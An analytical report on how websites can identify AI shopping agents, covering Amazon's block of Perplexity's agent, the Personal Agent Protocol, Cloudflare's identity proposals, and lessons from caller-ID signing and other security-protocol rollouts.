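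Perplexity makes a reasonable case for access but doesn't explain why Amazon shouldn't know that an agent is present. Amazon's case for disclosure is stronger, but under its terms it uses disclosure to restrict agents that compete with its own. An agent maker would more readily accept a rule that required disclosure but didn't cut off the customer's account.

### The Personal Agent Protocol

The Personal Agent Protocol, or Poppy, is meant to give agents a reason to declare themselves. Meta and Sierra, which makes customer service agents for companies, announced it on 6 October 2026, just over two weeks after Amazon's block. Personal Agent Protocol's *An open protocol for every company and every personal agent* describes companies' present choice as "all or nothing", between shutting an agent out and accepting one with all of the customer's powers. It argues that companies are wasting effort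 on detecting agents, and agents on evading detection.

Under the protocol, the water filter shop would publish a file with connection instructions for agents at `/.well-known/poppy.json`. Dana's agent could then check stock as a guest. If it needed her account, she would sign in on the shop's page through OAuth and choose whether the agent could make changes or only read. The shop would decide which agents to admit and what they could do. One session would cover the agent's use of the shop's website and software interface, and any conversation with the shop's own agent.

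The agent gets faster and more reliable access, and the shop gets a record of what each session did. However, the protocol lets a company accept an agent that signs in with the customer's email address and password. This may be convenient for a company with an old login system, but the agent then has a credential that also works outside the protocol.

The permissions are also broad. poppy.md's *Poppy (Personal Agent Protocol)* (2026), an independent tracker, noted in October that "read-only" and "write" were the only choices, with finer limits planned. Permission to write wouldn't by itself limit an agent to "one filter for less than $40", so the shop would still need its own limit on baskets.

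*Sierra Personal Agent Protocol* (Neely, 2026) lists Genesys, Instinct, Rocket, Shopify, Stripe and Walmart as the other companies developing the protocol. The list may be incomplete, since the tracker counts ten organisations at launch. Amazon isn't on it, and neither are OpenAI and Google, whose agents Amazon also plans to block. If other agent makers stay out, shops will have to support several ways of recognising agents.

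The first draft of the specification came out on 9 October, three days after the announcement, and *Poppy Arrived Through The Platforms* (Lane, 2026) counts four drafts in a month. Version 1.0 was out by mid-November. By then the project had more than 100 design partners, every Shopify shop was publishing a Poppy file automatically, and Muse was checking for one on every website it visited, according to PyTorchKR's *Personal Agent Protocol 1.0 공개* (2026).

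*個人代理協議Poppy 1.0登場 Shopify與銀行巨頭搶先支援AI串接* (葉, 2026) reports that, among early adopters, the financial company Mercury lets agents check balances and start payments, and Turkish Airlines lets them manage bookings. Synchrony, a consumer lender, is still testing.

A site can publish a Poppy file that some agents can't use. PyTorchKR checked three Shopify shops and Mercury on 17 November and found that all four had version 0.4 files, which are incompatible with version 1.0. An agent that supported only version 1.0 couldn't have used any of them. Shopify can presumably update all its shops at once, just as it added the files. But anyone who measures adoption by counting Poppy files should also check whether an agent can complete a task with them.

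Poppy and Visa's protocol do different jobs, although Dina calls them rivals. Poppy sets up an agent's access to a company. Signed approvals, and payments tied to them, were still on its roadmap in November. Shopify and Stripe support both projects, and for now a shop may well need both.

### Cloudflare's proposal and the Hashed User ID

Cloudflare published its own response on 5 November, a position paper by Bryan Becker about cloud-based agents such as Muse and OpenAI's dots. It lists 14 problems that these agents cause for websites. Rijo quotes its central rule, the Intermediation Principle, under which the relationship between users and websites, and everyone's security duties, "must be upheld regardless of intermediation". This means a shop should be able to recognise Dana, serve her and hold her responsible as if she had come in person. It should also be able to hold the operator responsible,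 because an agent can do things that no person could, such as opening 300 baskets in an afternoon.

Websites could once block proxies and ask people to visit without them. The paper argues that this stops being practical once most traffic comes through agents. It predicts that agent traffic may soon overtake human browsing, but gives no current figure or date. The case for better identification doesn't depend on that prediction, since one faulty agent can cause trouble for a small shop.

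For the longer term, Cloudflare proposes a scale with four levels of user identity and a Trusted Agent Delegation coalition to take the work to standards bodies, including the IETF. It hasn't named the coalition's members. The scheme needs operators to pass on information about their users, so a coalition that included Meta and OpenAI would be much more credible than one made up of websites and security companies.

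Cloudflare also described three controls that its customers could use that week. They can see which personal agents visit, block some agents only on pages with advertisements, and use a *Hashed User ID* to act against one account behind a shared agent. A shop that has trouble with one Muse user therefore doesn't have to block all the others.

That solves a problem with signatures that identify only a platform. An ID that differs at each website works like the pairwise pseudonyms described earlier, but one that is the same everywhere can be used to track Dana across the web. The scheme also depends on whoever assigns the ID, since an operator that wanted to protect a troublesome customer could give that customer a new one for every visit.

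However, the Hashed User ID would have been the wrong tool for the 300 baskets. Dana asked for one filter, and the fault was in the sub-agent's software. Blocking her ID would have stopped her order, but the next customer's order could have set off the same bug. A shop needs to know whether a problem is limited to one user or appears across many users of the same agent. If it appears across many, the shop should block the operator.

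### What Cloudflare stands to gain

Cloudflare sells protection to websites, so a paper arguing that websites bear nearly all the costs of agents is also good marketing. Its *See the agents, set the terms* (2026) promoted the new controls the day before the paper appeared. In September, Cloudflare's *The Internet has a second audience* (2026) had offered website owners tools to see who visits, decide who gets in and charge for access. All of these controls and tools are worth more if websites can identify agents.

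Cloudflare also sells products for the agents themselves. During a week of launches in August, it introduced Kitesurf, a browser built for agents. *Cloudflare Gives AI Agents Wallets That Pay For What They Access* (Manic, 2026) describes wallets that let agents pay for what they use and come with an optional identity. Cloudflare could therefore provide an agent's browser and wallet, the check that a shop runs on visiting agents, and the system that charges them for access.

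This isn't a reason to dismiss the diagnosis, since Cloudflare sees a lot of traffic and describes the shop's problem accurately. It also has customers on both sides, which gives it some reason not to block too much. A better test is whether a website that uses another gateway, or none, could apply the same identity scheme. Anyone can verify a Web Bot Auth signature, but the controls announced in November are for Cloudflare's customers. The planned standards work will show how much of the design Cloudflare is willing to share.

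### A few companies can decide for everyone

Concentration helps a scheme get adopted. Shopify's merchants didn't have to read the Personal Agent Protocol or create a file, just as most website owners did nothing to get their certificates logged. If Cloudflare, Shopify and the two largest card networks all treated identified agents better, most operators would, within months, have a strong reason to sign their agents' requests.

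The same power makes it easy to exclude rivals. A browser applied one rule to every certificate, and software could check it. Amazon decides which agents to admit while offering a competing assistant, so an outsider can't easily tell a security decision from a commercial one. Amazon's security concerns about Muse may be sincere, but it would have had a business reason to block Muse even without them.

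If card networks, shop platforms and other gateways each add an approval process like the one Agent Community criticise at Cloudflare, a small operator might spend more time on applications than on its product. A large company such as Meta has the resources to complete them all. Strict identification could then leave a few big agents handling most shopping. Their actions would be easier to attribute, but users would not necessarily be better off.

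Users can lose access without doing anything wrong. Muse customers can still shop on Amazon themselves but can't delegate the task. If a gateway rejects someone's agent, it may block that agent from thousands of websites, and the user may have no obvious place to complain.

Neely suggests that a business ask who sets a protocol's default terms, whether those terms can change without notice, and whether an uncertified agent can still reach the business. The defaults matter most because most people will accept them. Neely also points out that a company that sees sessions across many businesses learns about demand that no single business can see, which could help it target advertising or charge some people more.

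Competition limits the power of these enforcers somewhat. A shop can change gateways, and a retailer that turns agents away may lose their users' orders to one that lets them in. Walmart, Amazon's biggest rival in American retail, is helping to develop the Personal Agent Protocol. If agents bring Walmart many customers, blocking them will cost Amazon a lot of money. Competitive pressure is weaker where a shop depends on a single platform, or where every large gateway uses the same list of approved agents.

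## How much coverage an identity signal needs

When an agent's request reaches the water filter shop without a signature, the omission means almost nothing if hardly any agents sign. It becomes a strong warning only once almost all legitimate requests are signed.

### What a missing signature tells the shop

Suppose the shop gets 100,000 requests from agents in a month, and 5,000 of them are abusive. A tenth of the abusive requests carry a valid signature, which leaves 4,500 without one. All these inputs are invented for illustration. Let *b* be the abusive share of all requests, *a* the share of abusive requests with a signature, and *s* the share of legitimate requests with one. The chance that an unsigned request is abusive is

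P = *b*(1 − *a*) / [*b*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *b*)(1 − *s*)].

If 20% of the 95,000 legitimate requests carry a signature, 76,000 don't. The 4,500 unsigned abusive requests are then 5.6% of all unsigned requests. The shop already knew that 5% of all requests were abusive, so it learns almost nothing from a missing signature.

| Legitimate requests with a signature | Legitimate requests without one (5% case) | Abusive share of unsigned requests, if 5% of all are abusive | The same, if 1% of all are abusive |
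|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 76,000 | 5.6% | 1.1% |
| 50% | 47,500 | 8.7% | 1.8% |
| 90% | 9,500 | 32% | 8.3% |
| 99% | 950 | 83% | 48% |
| 99.9% | 95 | 98% | 90% |

A missing signature multiplies the odds of abuse by (1 − *a*)/(1 − *s*), which is about 1.1 at 20% coverage, 9 at 90% and 90 at 99%. Raising coverage from 90% to 99% cuts the number of unsigned legitimate requests by nine tenths. About 95% of legitimate requests must carry a signature before an unsigned request is more likely than not to be abusive. If abuse is rarer, at 1% of requests, the threshold rises to about 99%.

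At 90% coverage, a shop that refused all unsigned requests would turn away 9,500 legitimate ones to stop 4,500 abusive ones. It could reasonably impose a milder penalty, such as a limit of three baskets for unsigned agents, which would hardly affect honest agents.

A verifier can also apply a strict rule to a group where coverage is already high, as Chrome did when it limited its general logging rule to new certificates.

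### What a valid signature tells it

A valid signature is useful even if only one operator signs. If finder.example, the firm behind the sub-agent, were the only one, the shop could still recognise its requests, count its baskets and contact it.

This is because a signature lets the shop block abusive signers by domain name and leave the rest alone, which it can't do with unsigned requests. Signers don't behave much better than other senders. At 20% coverage in the example, 500 of the 19,500 signed requests are abusive, or 2.6%, compared with 4,500 of the unsigned ones, or 5.6%.

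### Losses along a chain

Dana's order passes through several firms, and any of them may drop the identity of the firm before it. If each of four hops independently preserves identity 90% of the time, about 66% of actions (0.9⁴) stay traceable from end to end. To keep 90% of actions traceable, each hop would have to preserve identity 97.4% of the time.

These losses also weaken the evidence from a missing signature. Suppose 99% of legitimate requests are signed when sent, but only 66% of signatures arrive intact, regardless of the sender. The abusive share of unsigned requests reaching the shop falls from 83% to about 12%, because most of them now come from honest operators whose signatures were lost.

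Assuming that hops fail independently is convenient, but real failures may well cluster. If the same tenth of actions lost their identity at all four hops, 90% would remain traceable, compared with only 60% if each hop lost a different tenth. An abuser can also deliberately choose a route with a hop that drops signatures.

### Caller ID: signatures that disappear on the way

American phone companies have run into this problem on a large scale. They sign caller ID information using a set of standards called STIR/SHAKEN, intended to stop callers from displaying somebody else's number. The FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026), a notice from the US telecoms regulator, describes the process:

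1. The caller's phone company creates a token with the calling number, its own name and a grade of A, B or C. An A means that it knows the customer and the customer's right to use the number. A B means that it knows only the customer, and a C means that it can vouch for neither.
2. It signs the token and puts it in a header of the message that sets up the call.
3. Any companies in between pass the header along.
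4. The recipient's phone company verifies the signature and can use the result to help it decide whether to block or label the call.

No published figure seems to exist for the share of all US calls that carry a signature when they start. The closest figures come from TNS, a company that sells call analysis. TNS (2026) found signatures on 85% of traffic between the seven largest carriers in 2025, but on 17.5% of traffic between smaller carriers. Among calls that started with carriers outside the top seven, TNS (2025) put the share at 21% for the first half of 2025.

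TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026) reports that 54.8% of the calls its customers received had signatures, the highest share the company had seen. The share was 42.7% in March (*STIR/SHAKEN statistics from March 2026*, 2026). TransNexus sells call-signing software, and its customers aren't a random sample of phone companies. The sample may also have changed, since the company described it as "well over a hundred" providers in *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from September 2025* (2025) and as "hundreds" by August 2026.

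Part of the gap comes from carriers that don't sign, but much of it comes from signatures lost in transit. TNS (2024) reported that in 2023, 85% of traffic between the largest carriers carried signatures, but only 17% of their calls to smaller carriers arrived with one. If the large carriers signed both kinds of call equally often, only about one in five signatures on calls to smaller carriers arrived.

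The cause is old equipment. The signature travels in a header that exists only on networks that carry calls as internet data. Older switched networks transmit the voice and the phone numbers but have nowhere to put the header, so a call that crosses even one older segment loses its signature. Smaller carriers have been slower to replace these networks.

This explains how participation can grow while coverage falls. STI-GA (2026), the industry body that governs the system, counted more than 1,900 authorised phone companies after over 550 joined in 2025. In March 2026, TransNexus saw the share of calls arriving signed fall even as the number of authorised companies rose, and it blamed the older segments. A count of operators that have published signing keys could mislead people about coverage among agents in the same way.

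Some of the loss may be deliberate. TransNexus suspects, in its *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from December 2025*, that some signers route calls over older segments to "launder their identity". Telecompetitor's *Top Tier Carriers Strengthening Robocall Mitigation with Signed Traffic Success* (2025) also reports that robocallers have exploited circuits that strip signatures.

### What an unsigned call is worth as evidence

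The August figures make it possible to check the formula's assumptions against real traffic. TransNexus classified 3.2% of all calls as robocalls.

| Grade on the call | Share of calls | Robocalls among them |
|---|---|---|
| A | 33.8% | 1.6% |
| B | 5.7% | 3.8% |
| C | 8.0% | 7.8% |
| None of these | 52.5% | About 3.5% |

The last row follows from the other three and the overall rate. It includes some signed calls, because the three grades add up to less than the 54.8% of calls with signatures. On these figures, a call without a grade was barely more likely than average to be a robocall. About 43% of robocalls had a grade, compared with 48% of other calls, so the assumption that a tenth of abusive requests have signatures may be much too low. But not all robocalls are illegal, so they are only loosely comparable to abusive requests.

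The grade was more informative than the lack of one. Calls with a C were nearly five times as likely to be robocalls as calls with an A. But phone companies award the grades themselves, and the ten signers with the highest proportion of robocalls gave an A to 71% of the calls they signed. TransNexus' *Comments on STIR/SHAKEN efficacy* reports that five organisations complained to the regulator about undeserved As, and eight said that older segments of the phone network undermine the system.

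Signatures help investigators even when not every company signs. STI-GA says they make it faster to trace a call, because each one identifies the company that put the call on the network.

The FCC's *Enhancing STIR-SHAKEN to Combat Illegal Robocalls* (2026) proposes to close the gaps by banning routing that strips signatures, requiring companies to block unauthenticated calls, and making companies in the middle of a route sign calls that reach them unsigned. The last measure would raise the share of calls that arrive signed, but the new signature would identify the company in the middle rather than the one where the call started.

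Carriers disagree about what to do about the older networks. Standards exist for authenticating calls across them, but the one that sends the signature with the call requires an agreement between each pair of companies, according to the Cloud Communications Alliance's *Non-IP Networks and STIR/SHAKEN*. Dreid (2026) reports in *AT&T Says Robocall Call ID Fixes Must Focus On IP Networks* that AT&T opposes requiring these methods while the industry is trying to retire the equipment. INCOMPAS and CCA (2025), two carrier associations, want rules for connecting modern networks directly.

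### Why nobody wants to go first

Economists had a model for this kind of problem long before agents. Ozment and Schechter (2006), in *Bootstrapping the Adoption of Internet Security Protocols*, start from the observation that many security tools become more useful as more people adopt them. One version of their model gives each adopter a benefit of

B(*x*) = ln(1 + (e^*M* − 1)*x*),

where *x* is the share of users who have adopted and *M* is the benefit once everyone has. A user adopts when B(*x*) exceeds the cost. With a maximum benefit of 3 and a cost of 1, that happens once about 9% of users have adopted. Below that tipping point nobody moves alone, although everyone would be better off if they all moved.

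Authentication is harder because a receiver that refuses unsigned messages loses contact with honest people who don't sign. If that loss is 4(1 − *x*), the tipping point in the same example rises from 9% to about 61%. The numbers are invented, but the loss raises the tipping point in general. A receiver that accepts unsigned messages avoids this loss but gives up most of the protection.

Their solution is to let senders announce that they have adopted authentication. A domain's owner would publish a signed statement in the DNS that all the domain's messages are authenticated. Receivers could then reject unsigned messages that claim to come from that domain and accept unsigned messages from everyone else. A missing signature would therefore be informative for that domain even if few others sign. DMARC's policy records do much the same for email, though often without the DNS signature.

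Ozment and Schechter list six ways to get past the tipping point. Most of these examples are more recent than their paper.

| Approach | Example |
|---|---|
| Require everyone to adopt | Chrome's rule for all new public certificates |
| Require enough users to adopt that others follow | Gmail's rules for bulk senders |
| Bundle it with something people want | Account access for agents that declare themselves |
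| Start inside one organisation | SSH, a tool for logging in to remote computers securely |
| Get a group to move together | Google and Yahoo's joint email requirements |
| Lower the cost | Cloudflare logging its customers' certificates for them |

SSH spread easily because a company could switch its own servers and get nearly all the benefit at once. Website encryption spread more slowly. Visa and Mastercard required online merchants to use it, and merchants did, but the rest of the web didn't follow. In 2006 there were fewer than 300,000 website certificates, compared with 40 million registered .com names. Most websites eventually adopted encryption, but the card companies' rule hadn't been enough to make them do so. A card network's rules for agents could similarly have little effect beyond checkout.

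The model assumes that each user bears the burden of adoption and gets the benefit. With agents, the operator bears the burden of signing, but the shop gets much of the benefit. More adoption won't fix this mismatch by itself.

### What successful protocols had in common

In *What Makes for a Successful Protocol?*, Thaler and Aboba (2008) compared internet protocols that spread with those that didn't. They concluded that the most important factors early on were meeting a real need and being *incrementally deployable*, meaning that early adopters benefit even if the rest of the internet does nothing. Good technical design mattered much less. The first widely used encryption for wireless networks, WEP, had serious flaws but spread because there was no alternative and each network could switch it on independently.

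They also found that adoption is easiest when the people who do the work also benefit. Multicast, which sends one stream of data efficiently to many recipients, did not meet this condition between networks. Every router along the path had to support it, but the benefits went mainly to the applications at the ends.

Web Bot Auth passes the first test better than a full delegation chain does, because one operator can sign and one shop can check without anyone else's help. A complete record from Dana to the shop needs every firm in between to cooperate, which makes it more like multicast. Thaler and Aboba suggest waiting five to ten years before judging an average protocol a failure, so it is far too early to judge either one a failure.

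*Planning for Protocol Adoption and Subsequent Transitions* (Thaler, 2017) describes how to manage a change once people want it. A good plan explains what each party gains, sets conditions for moving from one phase to the next, measures progress and includes a way to reverse the change. Chrome's staged rollout had several of these elements. Thaler also warns that attackers can choose the weaker system while the old and new ones coexist, much as robocallers can choose an old phone circuit.

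One of Thaler's examples shows how intermediaries can hold up a change that doesn't benefit them. Explicit Congestion Notification lets routers signal that a network is busy before they start dropping data. When it appeared, some home routers crashed on receiving the signals and firewalls began removing the signals, so deployment stalled for years. It recovered after makers of server software began supporting the signals whenever a client asked for them, which carried little risk. Support among the million most popular websites rose from almost nothing in 2008 to 65% in late 2014.

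Competitors may also hesitate because the first to change can lose customers if something breaks. For World IPv6 Day, a trial of the internet's newer addressing system, the Internet Society persuaded rival companies to make the change on the same day, so none took that risk alone. A shop that refuses unsigned agents faces a similar risk.

### The rollouts compared

| | Web certificate logging | Email authentication | Caller ID signing | Agent request signing |
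|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who does most of the work | Certificate authorities | Domain owners and the services that send their mail | Phone companies | Operators or the platforms that run their agents |
| Who enforces | Browser makers | Mailbox providers | The US regulator and the industry's governing body | Individual websites and gateways, if they choose to |
| Penalty | The site doesn't open | Delay, spam folder or rejection | Loss of the right to sign; other companies must refuse calls from unregistered ones | Usually none for a missing signature |
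| Do early adopters gain alone? | Little, until browsers reject unlogged certificates | Some, at receivers that check | Some, through faster tracing | Yes, at websites that recognise them |
| How concentrated the enforcers are | A few browser makers | A few large mailbox providers | One national regulator | Several gateways, shop platforms and retailers with different rules |
| Do intermediaries alter the content? | No | Mailing lists often do | No, but older networks drop the signature | Agents and tool gateways often do |
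| Who reads the record | Domain owners, monitoring services and researchers | Domain owners who ask for reports | Phone companies and investigators | The shop or its gateway, in its own logs |

The most awkward difference between agents and certificates or email is that people also visit websites, and they don't sign their requests. Every secure public website needs a certificate, so a browser can treat missing proof that the certificate was logged as a fault. A normal email names a sending domain, so the receiver can look up that domain's policy. But an unsigned web request could come from a person, and it needn't name anyone whose policy the website could look up.

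Suppose the shop also gets 100,000 legitimate requests from people and can't distinguish them from agents' requests. Even if 99% of legitimate agent requests are signed, only about 4% of unsigned requests would be abusive, down from 83%. More signing by agents can't solve this, because most unsigned requests would come from people. A strict rule makes more sense on an interface meant only for software, where an unsigned request can't come from someone using an ordinary browser.

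Agents also change what they pass on. When a tool gateway writes a new request, the earlier signature doesn't cover it, and a better connection can't fix that. A signature lost on an old phone network is easier to fix this way, because the network still delivers the same call.

Certificate authorities raised coverage for millions of websites by changing their own software, and agent platforms could sign for their customers just as easily. But a platform's signature may name only the platform, while a certificate logged by an authority still names the website. Phone companies had a similar problem because some let another company sign their calls with that company's certificate. The regulator ordered them to use their own certificates, and STI-GA reports that most of the 550 newcomers signed up over four months in 2025. No regulator has given agent platforms a similar order, so for now each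 platform decides whether its customers get separate keys.
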